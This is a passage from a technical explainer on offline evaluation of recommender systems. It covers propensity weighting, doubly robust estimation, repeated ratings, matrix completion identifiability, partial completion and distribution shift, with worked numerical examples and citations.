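The weighting almost completely removed this severe bias. But the researchers had set the chances themselves, so they knew them exactly, and they gave no entry a chance of zero. Schnabel and colleagues also report that a factor model trained with such weights predicted substantially better on real data, where the chances had to be estimated.

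### When the chances are wrong or zero

In the example with 10,000 entries, suppose that half of the second group had a 10% chance of being observed and the other half had none. The data would still contain about 400 ratings from the group, and a researcher who assumed a uniform 5% chance would still estimate the error at 0.50. But the model's errors on the 4,000 unobservable entries could be anything, so its true error could be between 0.26 and 0.66. Schnabel and colleagues assume the overlap condition, which rules out this case, but the observed ratings can't establish that it holds.

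Entries with a very small chance of being sampled are also a problem. Ledent and colleagues note that an existing guarantee for weighted matrix completion contains a factor of one over the smallest such chance in the table, so the guarantee weakens as that chance shrinks. Their own guarantee holds even when many entries have no chance of being sampled, but it covers only the model's error on the distribution the ratings were drawn from.

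Even when overlap holds, the researcher has to know the chances. If the researcher puts the second group's chance at 8% instead of 5%, the weighted error falls to 0.32. One remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which raises the estimate to 0.46 in this example. Schnabel and colleagues found that this version has only a negligible bias when the chances are right. *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) cites them for the point that estimated chances need only be better than assuming every entry equally likely. That is enough to improve on the ordinary test error, but estimating the true error accurately requires accurate chances.

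*Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024) describes another remedy, the doubly robust estimator. It guesses the model's loss on every entry and uses the weighted ratings only to correct the guesses. The estimate is right on average if either the guesses or the chances of being observed are right. Suppose we guess a loss of 0.5 for the second group when it is really 0.6, and again use a chance of 8% instead of 5%. With the first group's figures correct, the estimate is 0.47, because the two mistakes multiply, which leaves a smaller error than the wrong guess alone would. For entries with no chance of being observed, there is no correction, so the estimate is just the guess.

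Weighting also makes an estimate noisier. In the original example, Schnabel and colleagues' bound for independently observed entries gives a 95% margin of 0.19, compared with 0.036 from Hoeffding's bound for 1,400 random entries. Both bounds are worst-case guarantees. The usual normal approximation gives margins of about 0.06 for the weighted sample and 0.03 for the random one, so the weighted sample is about as precise as a random sample roughly a fifth of its size.

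*The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) calls this variability a major difficulty in practice, and *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that the method isn't viable in production. In its example, the old system showed an item once, with a probability of 0.01, and the user clicked. The estimated click rate for a new system that always shows the item is 1/0.01, or 10,000%. Capping the weights avoids such impossible figures, but the choice of cap can determine which system looks better.

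This verdict was too broad, since Netflix uses the method as its main offline measure. The method works well for choosing one image for a title, because each candidate can have a reasonable chance of being shown, but not for choosing a whole page of recommendations, because the old system may never have shown that exact page.

### Asking the same person twice

Even a perfectly random test sample measures more than the model's mistakes, because it also picks up the noise in people's ratings. If we take the user's average opinion as the real value of the entry, then for squared loss

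expected test error = model error + noise variance.

A test error of 1 could come from a perfect model and erratic users, or from a poor model and consistent users, so we can't tell from the test error alone how much room for improvement is left. We can still use it to compare two models on the same entries, because the noise adds the same amount to both errors on average.

Two independent ratings of the same entry can separate model error from noise. Suppose a user is equally likely to give a film 3 or 4 stars, so the average opinion is 3.5, and a model predicts 3. The model error is 0.5², or 0.25. A single rating gives a squared error of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. With two ratings, we multiply the two differences from the prediction instead of squaring one of them. The product is 1 if both ratings are 4 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25, which equals the model error. The noise averages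 out because a high first rating doesn't make a high second rating more likely.

Carpentier, Klopp and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive confidence sets for matrix completion*, use this to attach an error margin to a completed table. They fit the table to half of the data, find entries that occur more than once in the other half, and average the products. Their confidence set contains every table within a certain distance of the fitted one. Such a set is called honest if it contains the real table with at least the promised probability, whichever table that is. It adapts to the rank if it is small when the real table has low rank, even if nobody knows the rank beforehand.

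If a table's entries are sampled uniformly at random and the same entry can come up repeatedly, honest confidence sets that adapt to the table's rank exist even when the noise variance is unknown. If each entry is seen at most once, such sets do not exist in general. The difference is surprising because the two kinds of sample are almost equally good for estimating the table itself.

The proof compares two worlds. In a simplified version, every rating is +1 or −1. In the first world, the real table is 0 everywhere and each rating is a fair coin toss. In the second, half of the entries are 0.5 and half are −0.5, in a complicated pattern, and a rating is +1 with probability 75% where the entry is 0.5 and 25% where it is −0.5. A model that predicts 0 everywhere has a test error of 1 in both worlds, but its model error is 0 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Repeated ratings of the same entry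 would distinguish the worlds, because two such ratings agree 50% of the time in the first and 62.5% in the second. With only one rating per entry, distinguishing them requires detecting the pattern itself, which Carpentier and colleagues make too faint to detect.

If we know the noise variance, we can subtract it from the test error, and honest confidence sets that adapt to the rank exist for both kinds of sample. *Constructing confidence sets for the matrix completion problem* (Carpentier, Klopp and Löffler, 2018) gives a practical way to compute these sets when each entry is seen at most once.

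Repeats are rare when ratings are sampled at random. With 100,000 random ratings from a table the size of MovieLens 100k, the second half would contain about 790 repeated pairs. On a five-star scale, the guaranteed 95% margin in the 2017 paper would then be about 5 squared stars, which is too wide to be useful. The typical error is much smaller, and the margin is about 0.08 if the model's errors and the noise both follow bell curves with a variance of 0.5. A researcher who can choose whom to ask could get more pairs by returning to the same people.

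In *Active multiple matrix completion with adaptive confidence sets*, Locatelli, Carpentier and Valko (2019) suggest giving users an incentive to rate things more than once. They think this is most realistic for music, since people often replay songs, and for tastings in which subjects get the same sample again a week later. For films, they suggest asking for a second opinion after some time.

The second answer must be independent of the first. If users remember their rating and repeat it, the product is the ordinary squared error, which still includes all the noise. The repeated entries must also be a random sample of the target. People replay the songs they like, so pairs collected passively from a streaming service would measure the model's error on favourite songs.

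## When do the observed entries settle the missing ones?

Collecting random or repeated ratings is expensive, so it would help if the ratings a site already has could determine the rest. They can if the full table is simple enough and no other table that simple fits the observed ratings. A model that finds this table also predicts the unobserved entries correctly, so nobody has to collect test data for them. Whether this happens depends on the table, which entries are observed, and how much noise there is.

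### Tables with their information spread out

A table can have low rank and still have all its information in a few entries. Candès and Recht give the example of a large table with a 1 in one corner and 0 everywhere else. Its rank is one, but someone who sees a random 90% of its entries has a 10% chance of seeing only zeros, and would then have no reason to expect a 1 among the missing entries.

Their condition for ruling out such tables is called incoherence. In a rank-one table with n users, take each user's factor, square it, and divide by the sum of all the squares to get that user's share. The coherence is n times the largest share. If four users have the factors 1, 1, 1 and 1, each share is 1/4 and the coherence is 1, the lowest possible value. With the factors 3, 1, 1 and 1, the first user's share is 9/12 and the coherence is 3. With 1, 0, 0 and 0, it is 4, the highest possible. At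 rank r, we write the table as r perpendicular patterns and add up each user's shares across them, which gives

coherence = (n/r) × the largest combined share.

A table is incoherent if this number is low for both its users and its films. Candès and Recht prove that, for an incoherent n × n table of fairly low rank r, a number of uniformly random entries proportional to n^1.2 × r × log n is enough to recover every entry with high probability. The recovered table is the one with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the observed entries. For a million users, a million films and rank ten, the formula gives about 2.2 billion entries, or 0.2% of the table, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

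This is a much stronger conclusion than an average error, but it requires the kind of random sample that passive data collection doesn't provide. Such a sample would also allow an ordinary test without any assumption about rank.

### One rating more than the rank

Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak (2015), in *A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, ask which patterns of observed entries are enough when the entries are not chosen at random. In a table of rank r, a user's first r ratings determine that user's own factors, and one more rating gives an equation that the films' factors must satisfy. With d films, those factors have r(d − r) free numbers after we discount the mixing described earlier, so we need at least r(d − r) non-redundant equations.

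Their condition applies when each user has rated exactly r + 1 films. It requires r(d − r) users such that any n of them have together rated at least n/r + r different films. Almost every table of rank r then has only finitely many completions of that rank, and a few more well-placed ratings leave only one.

For the four-by-four table at rank one, the condition requires three users, any two of whom have together rated at least three films. It fails because any three users include two from the same block, who have rated only two films between them. If user 1 also rates film 3, we can use user 1's ratings of films 1 and 3, user 2's of films 1 and 2, and user 3's of films 3 and 4. The condition then holds, so the table has finitely many completions, which at rank one always means exactly one.

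Tsakiris (2020), in *Low-Rank Matrix Completion Theory via Plücker Coordinates*, reports that key arguments in that earlier work are now known to be problematic, and proves a related condition by other means. The condition divides the users into r groups, each of which must supply d − r equations, any n of which involve at least n + r films. With r groups there are finitely many completions, and with r + 1 groups there is only one, apart from possible exceptional tables. A user with more than r + 1 ratings can supply several equations, but they must all go into the same group.

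The earlier five-by-five pattern, which has infinitely many completions of rank two, shows why that last restriction matters. Users 1, 2, 4 and 5 have each rated three films and supply one equation each. User 3 has rated four films and supplies two. The total is six equations, which equals the 2 × (5 − 2) that rank two requires. If we could put user 3's two equations into different groups, both groups would pass the test, and we would wrongly conclude that there are finitely many completions. If we keep them together, one group fails however we divide the other users.

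Tsakiris's condition for a unique completion is sufficient but not necessary. In one of his examples, a six-by-five pattern of rank two has 18 observed entries and 18 free parameters. It doesn't meet the condition, but a computer algebra program shows that the completion is unique. For ranks above two, very little is known about exactly which patterns are enough.

### A certificate for a completed table

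For the version with r + 1 groups, Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues give a quick check. It draws random film factors, works out the equation that each user's choice of films would impose on them, and tests whether each group's equations are independent. If all the groups pass, any table of rank r that fits the data exactly is the right one, whatever algorithm produced it and however the ratings were collected. A random division of the users into groups often works, though the check doesn't find the best one. With 100 films, rank five and six random ratings per user, a group of 190 users passed more than 99.9% of the time. Six such groups make a table of 1,140 users with only 6% of its entries filled. MovieLens 100k is about as full, but its ratings are spread unevenly across films.

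Random ratings also satisfy the conditions with high probability if there are enough of them. For d films and failure probability ε, each user needs at least

max( 12 × (ln(d/ε) + 1), 2r )

random ratings, and there must be at least (r + 1)(d − r) users. With 1,000 films, rank ten and ε = 0.05, this means 131 ratings from each of 10,890 users. The same 131 ratings are enough for any rank up to 65, although the number of users needed rises to 61,710. Up to constant factors, the requirement per user is the larger of r and log d, and in a roughly square table we can't do with less. Fewer than r ratings leave a user's factors undetermined, and far fewer than log d random ratings per user would probably leave some film with none at all.

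Coherence doesn't appear in this formula because the result covers generic tables, which exclude special cases. Suppose 1,000 films belong to 100 clubs of ten films each. Every user belongs to one club, gives its films ratings that follow a single factor, and gives every other film a 0. This table has rank 100, so the formula gives 200 random ratings per user as enough. But about 11% of users will have rated none of their own club's ten films. All their observed ratings are 0, so no method can work out how they would rate those ten films. The theorem still holds, because tables with so many exact zeros have probability zero under its assumptions. But ratings from a site that serves many narrow interests may be closer to this table than to a generic one.

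### Can agreement confirm the rank?

All of this assumes that the rank is known. Pimentel-Alarcón and Nowak ask when a good fit is evidence that the assumed rank is right. Suppose that only finitely many tables of rank r fit the data, and then another user rates r + 1 films. If the real rank is higher than r, these ratings could be any combination of numbers, but each candidate table fits only combinations that satisfy its own equation. A generic user's ratings will satisfy none of these equations, so no table of rank r will fit. If one still fits, the real rank must be r.

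At rank one, for example, the data might imply that film 2's factor is twice film 1's. Everyone else who rates both films must then rate film 2 exactly twice as high, such as 2 for film 1 and 4 for film 2. If a user gives them 2 and 3 instead, the model is wrong.

Pimentel-Alarcón and Nowak assume that the real rank is at least r, which we know if we have tried every lower rank and none fits. Ashraphijuo, Wang and Aggarwal (2017), in *Rank Determination for Low-Rank Data Completion*, drop this assumption. For suitable patterns of observed entries, they conclude that the rank of any completion we find is an upper limit on the real rank. Checking exactly whether a pattern is suitable means going through all combinations of equations, so for large tables they rely on having enough entries observed at random instead.

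Both papers allow one user's equations to be split between groups, so both would count the five-by-five pattern as having finitely many completions. Their conclusion about the rank still holds for that pattern. In a generic table of rank three, the two blocks would imply different values for the centre entry, so no table of rank two would fit. If a table of rank two did fit, that would be good evidence for rank two, but the corner entries would remain undetermined. Likewise, the held-out tests on the four-by-four table support rank one but don't help determine t.

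### What noise does to exact results

An entry can be determined in principle and still be badly estimated. Suppose user 1's rating of film 3, which completes the four-by-four table of 1s, is recorded as 1.5 when the user's real opinion is 1. The only rank-one table that fits then has 1.5 in the rest of the upper-right block and 0.67 throughout the lower-left block, so one noisy rating makes half the table wrong. The exact conditions do not distinguish between two groups of users linked by a single rating and two groups linked by thousands.

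When the ratings are noisy and outnumber the free parameters, usually no table of the right rank fits them exactly. We then have to decide how close a fit is close enough, and a continuous range of tables may qualify. Another user's ratings will never match perfectly, so a mismatch could come from noise or from a missing factor.

Real tables also tend to have a few strong factors and many weak ones, so their rank is only approximately low. *Weighted matrix completion from non-random, non-uniform sampling patterns* (2019) gives error bounds for noisy observations of both exactly and approximately low-rank tables. The bound for approximately low rank is the square root of the bound for exactly low rank, so a bound of 0.01 on relative error in the exact case becomes 0.1 in the approximate case.

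Even when the right answer is unique, it can be hard to compute. Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues generated tables with only r + 1 ratings per column and kept those that passed their check, so each had a unique right answer. A standard algorithm completed every one of them incorrectly. Finding the right answer may require solving a large system of polynomial equations. The same algorithm worked well with more data, even when the data were noisy. In one set of simulations, with 500 rows and rank ten, it often succeeded with fewer than half of the entries, while earlier guarantees of Candès and Recht's kind would have required all of them.

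Chatterjee (2019), in *A deterministic theory of low rank matrix completion*, shows that if we only want large tables to be approximately right, the observed entries must remain dense however we reorder the rows and columns. Roughly, no reordering may produce a large block that is almost empty. The table of comedy fans and horror fans fails this condition even though half of it is observed, because sorting users and films by genre produces two large empty blocks. But the theorem concerns sequences of ever larger tables, and *Matrix Completion from General Deterministic Sampling Patterns* (2023) points out that it doesn't settle whether any particular table can be completed.

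### Completing only part of the table

When the data determine only part of the table, a model can predict that part and leave out the rest. Kanade and colleagues call this partial matrix completion. The model gives each entry a prediction and a confidence between 0 and 1. The aim is to maximise the total confidence, or coverage, while keeping the confidence-weighted average of the squared errors below a chosen tolerance.

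Their method first completes the table in a standard way. It then takes all differences between simple tables that are close to zero, on average, at the observed positions. Any of these could be the gap between the completed table and the real one. Finally, using only the positions of the ratings and not their values, it looks for the largest coverage that keeps the weighted average square of every such difference within the tolerance. In the table of comedy fans and horror fans, one such difference is zero on every observed entry and as large as the scale allows on every missing one, so the missing half must get almost no confidence.

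Here, a simple table is one with a small max-norm. To calculate it, we give each user and each film a list of factors, of any length, so that multiplying a user's factors by a film's matching factors and adding the products gives the table's entry for that pair. The size of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared factors. We multiply the size of the largest user list by the size of the largest film list, and the max-norm is the smallest product we can get from any choice of factors. For ratings between −1 and 1, a table of rank k has a max-norm of at most √k.

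If the ratings are drawn uniformly at random from some part of the table, which need not be known in advance, Kanade and colleagues guarantee that enough of them will give a coverage at least as large as that part, with an average squared error within the tolerance. If some entries are more likely to be drawn than others, the guaranteed coverage falls to one divided by the probability of the most likely entry. A single entry that accounts for 0.1% of the draws would reduce it to 1,000 entries, which is a serious limitation for data dominated by popular films.

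The number of ratings required is also large, a constant times about k(m + n)/ε² for an m × n table of rank k and tolerance ε. A table the size of MovieLens 100k has 1.6 million entries, but with rank ten and a tolerance of 0.1 (a typical error of about 0.6 stars on a five-star scale), the formula gives 2.6 million ratings times the constant. Finding the largest coverage exactly also seems computationally infeasible, and the guarantee for the efficient version requires 26 billion ratings in this example, again times a constant.

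In practice, the approach may work with far less data. Kanade and colleagues tried a third version, which improves the confidences step by step, on 250 users and 250 films from MovieLens, with 5,189 known ratings. A separate program filled in the missing entries, and they compared its predictions with further ratings they had set aside. Entries with higher confidence tended to have lower squared errors. But users had also chosen to give those ratings, so the experiment couldn't test the confidences for entries without ratings.

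### Finding entries for which a bound holds

Lee and Shraibman, in *Matrix Completion From any Given Set of Observations*, start from a fixed set of observed entries and look for a weighting of the unobserved ones under which they can bound the average error. They complete the table with the fitting table of smallest max-norm. The result may be wrong on unobserved entries, but its error on every observed entry is zero. We can therefore subtract any weights we like on the observed entries without changing the weighted error. If the remaining mixture of positive and negative weights is close to balanced for every simple table, the weighted error must be small. They prove that

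weighted average squared error ≤ 4 × Λ × (max-norm of the real table)²,

where Λ measures how far the weights are from being balanced in this way. An efficient optimisation finds the weighting with the smallest Λ, and this depends only on which entries are observed.

For the four-by-four table of 1s, the smallest possible Λ is 1. The real table has max-norm 1 if every entry is 1, so the bound on the average squared error is 4. That is the largest possible squared error on a scale from −1 to 1, and the bound can't be improved, because the missing entries could be −1.

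The bound is more useful when the missing entries form a complicated pattern instead of a few solid blocks. Lee and Shraibman cite an earlier result for tables in which every user and every film has d observed entries and the links between users and films are well mixed. In such tables, the average squared error over all entries is at most a constant times the squared max-norm divided by √d.

An evaluator can also set the weights to match the target distribution and compute Λ for them. If the optimisation chooses the weights, the bound may cover entries that nobody cares about. Either way, we need a limit on the max-norm of the real table, which is an assumption about people's tastes. The method also requires a perfect fit to the observed entries and doesn't allow for noise. *Weighted matrix completion from non-random, non-uniform sampling patterns* allows for noise, but only when each weight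 is a number for its row times a number for its column. It also replaces the optimisation with a simpler calculation. All these bounds limit average error, so they don't guarantee that any particular entry is right.

### Newcomers and obscure films

On many sites, heavy users have rated both popular and obscure films, while newcomers have rated only popular ones. Three of the four blocks of the ratings table are then filled, and the task is to predict the fourth, newcomers' ratings of obscure films. Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang, in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, study this kind of problem, in which each part of a case is familiar but the combination is new. Their examples include familiar objects photographed against new backgrounds.

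At rank one, a heavy user's ratings of a popular film and an obscure one, plus a newcomer's rating of the popular film, determine the newcomer's missing rating of the obscure film. At higher ranks, this works only if every factor that matters in the missing block also shows up in the heavy users' ratings of popular films. Suppose no popular film contains any romance. The heavy users' ratings can reveal how much romance each obscure film contains, but the newcomers have never rated a film with romance, so we can't tell how much they like it.

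This problem is milder when a factor is present but weak among the popular films. Simchowitz and colleagues allow a factor to be stronger in the new groups than in the familiar ones, up to a fixed ratio, and their error bound grows with that ratio.

Earlier results for data with non-random gaps required exactly low rank, or factor strengths that drop sharply after the first few. Simchowitz and colleagues allow a gradual decline. Ordinary fitting of a single model has a guarantee only if the strength of the i-th factor falls faster than 1/i⁴ and none of the fitted factors is too weak. Their two-stage method needs a decline only slightly faster than 1/i. It fits a model with more factors than necessary, drops the weak ones after a noticeable fall in strength, and then trains a smaller model on the data and the reduced model's predictions.

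We can partly check the assumptions by looking for factors that appear in the second or third block but not in the first, but we can't check whether the missing block has a factor of its own. For example, if many newcomers are children and many obscure films are frightening, the newcomers' reactions to those films may follow a pattern absent from all the existing ratings.

### What an evaluator can do

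A quick first step is to compute the k-core for several values of k. The test error of a rank-20 model is no evidence about users outside the 20-core, so a report should state how many such users there are. For users inside the core, the next step is to fit several models that match the data about equally well but differ as much as possible in their predictions for the missing entries, as Nickel did on MovieLens. The search should include different ranks and fits as loose as the noise in the ratings justifies.

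If every table that meets the assumptions puts a missing rating between 3.8 and 4.1 stars, and the assumptions are right, the real rating is in that range. But a search examines only some of these tables. If every observed rating is 1 and we allow rank two, ordinary training might return the all-ones table every time, even though any single missing entry could be −1. A large disagreement between the tables found therefore proves that the data don't determine an entry, but agreement doesn't prove that they do, because the search may have been too narrow. For generic tables without noise, the check with random film factors can show whether the observed entries determine the missing ones.

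The evaluator can then report an error only for the entries on which the models agree. Suppose these entries carry 60% of the target's weight, and the models' predictions on them differ by at most 0.05 on a loss from 0 to 1. If the real table is within the same range, a model's true error is at most 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4, or 0.43, since the loss on the other 40% could be as high as 1. This limit is weak, but reporting it is more honest than presenting a test error of 0.05 as if it applied to every entry.

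New ratings can shrink the remaining 40%. Nickel proposes two aims for collecting them. One is to raise the largest k for which the whole sample graph is its own k-core, so that the necessary condition holds for more complex tastes. The other is to choose a rank and bring more users and films into the core for that rank. Both measures are easy to compute, but they can miss the most valuable rating. In the four-by-four table, the whole graph is a 2-core with or without user 1's rating of film 3, so adding that rating improves neither measure. Models with t = 1 and t = 5 give different values for exactly this entry, so a search for such differences would have found it.

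An evaluator who can choose which films each user rates needs far fewer ratings than one who collects them at random. The simplest design would have r users rate every film and everyone else rate the same r films, but nobody will rate thousands of films. Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues suggest staggered lists. At rank two, the first user rates films 1 to 3, the second rates films 2 to 4, and so on to the last film, and two more groups of users then do the same. With 1,000 films and rank ten, 10,890 users would rate 11 films each, for a total of 119,790 ratings. This is only 990 more than the table's free parameters and less than a tenth of the number needed with random ratings. With so few ratings, noise would be a serious problem because errors could build up along the chain of overlapping lists, so a real study would need many more ratings per user.

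Ratings collected to resolve disagreements shouldn't also be used as the test set for the average error. They come from the entries that the existing data determine least, so a model will usually do worse on them than on the table as a whole. Once the model has been refitted to them, they can't be used to test it. To measure the average error, the evaluator needs a separate random sample from the target distribution.
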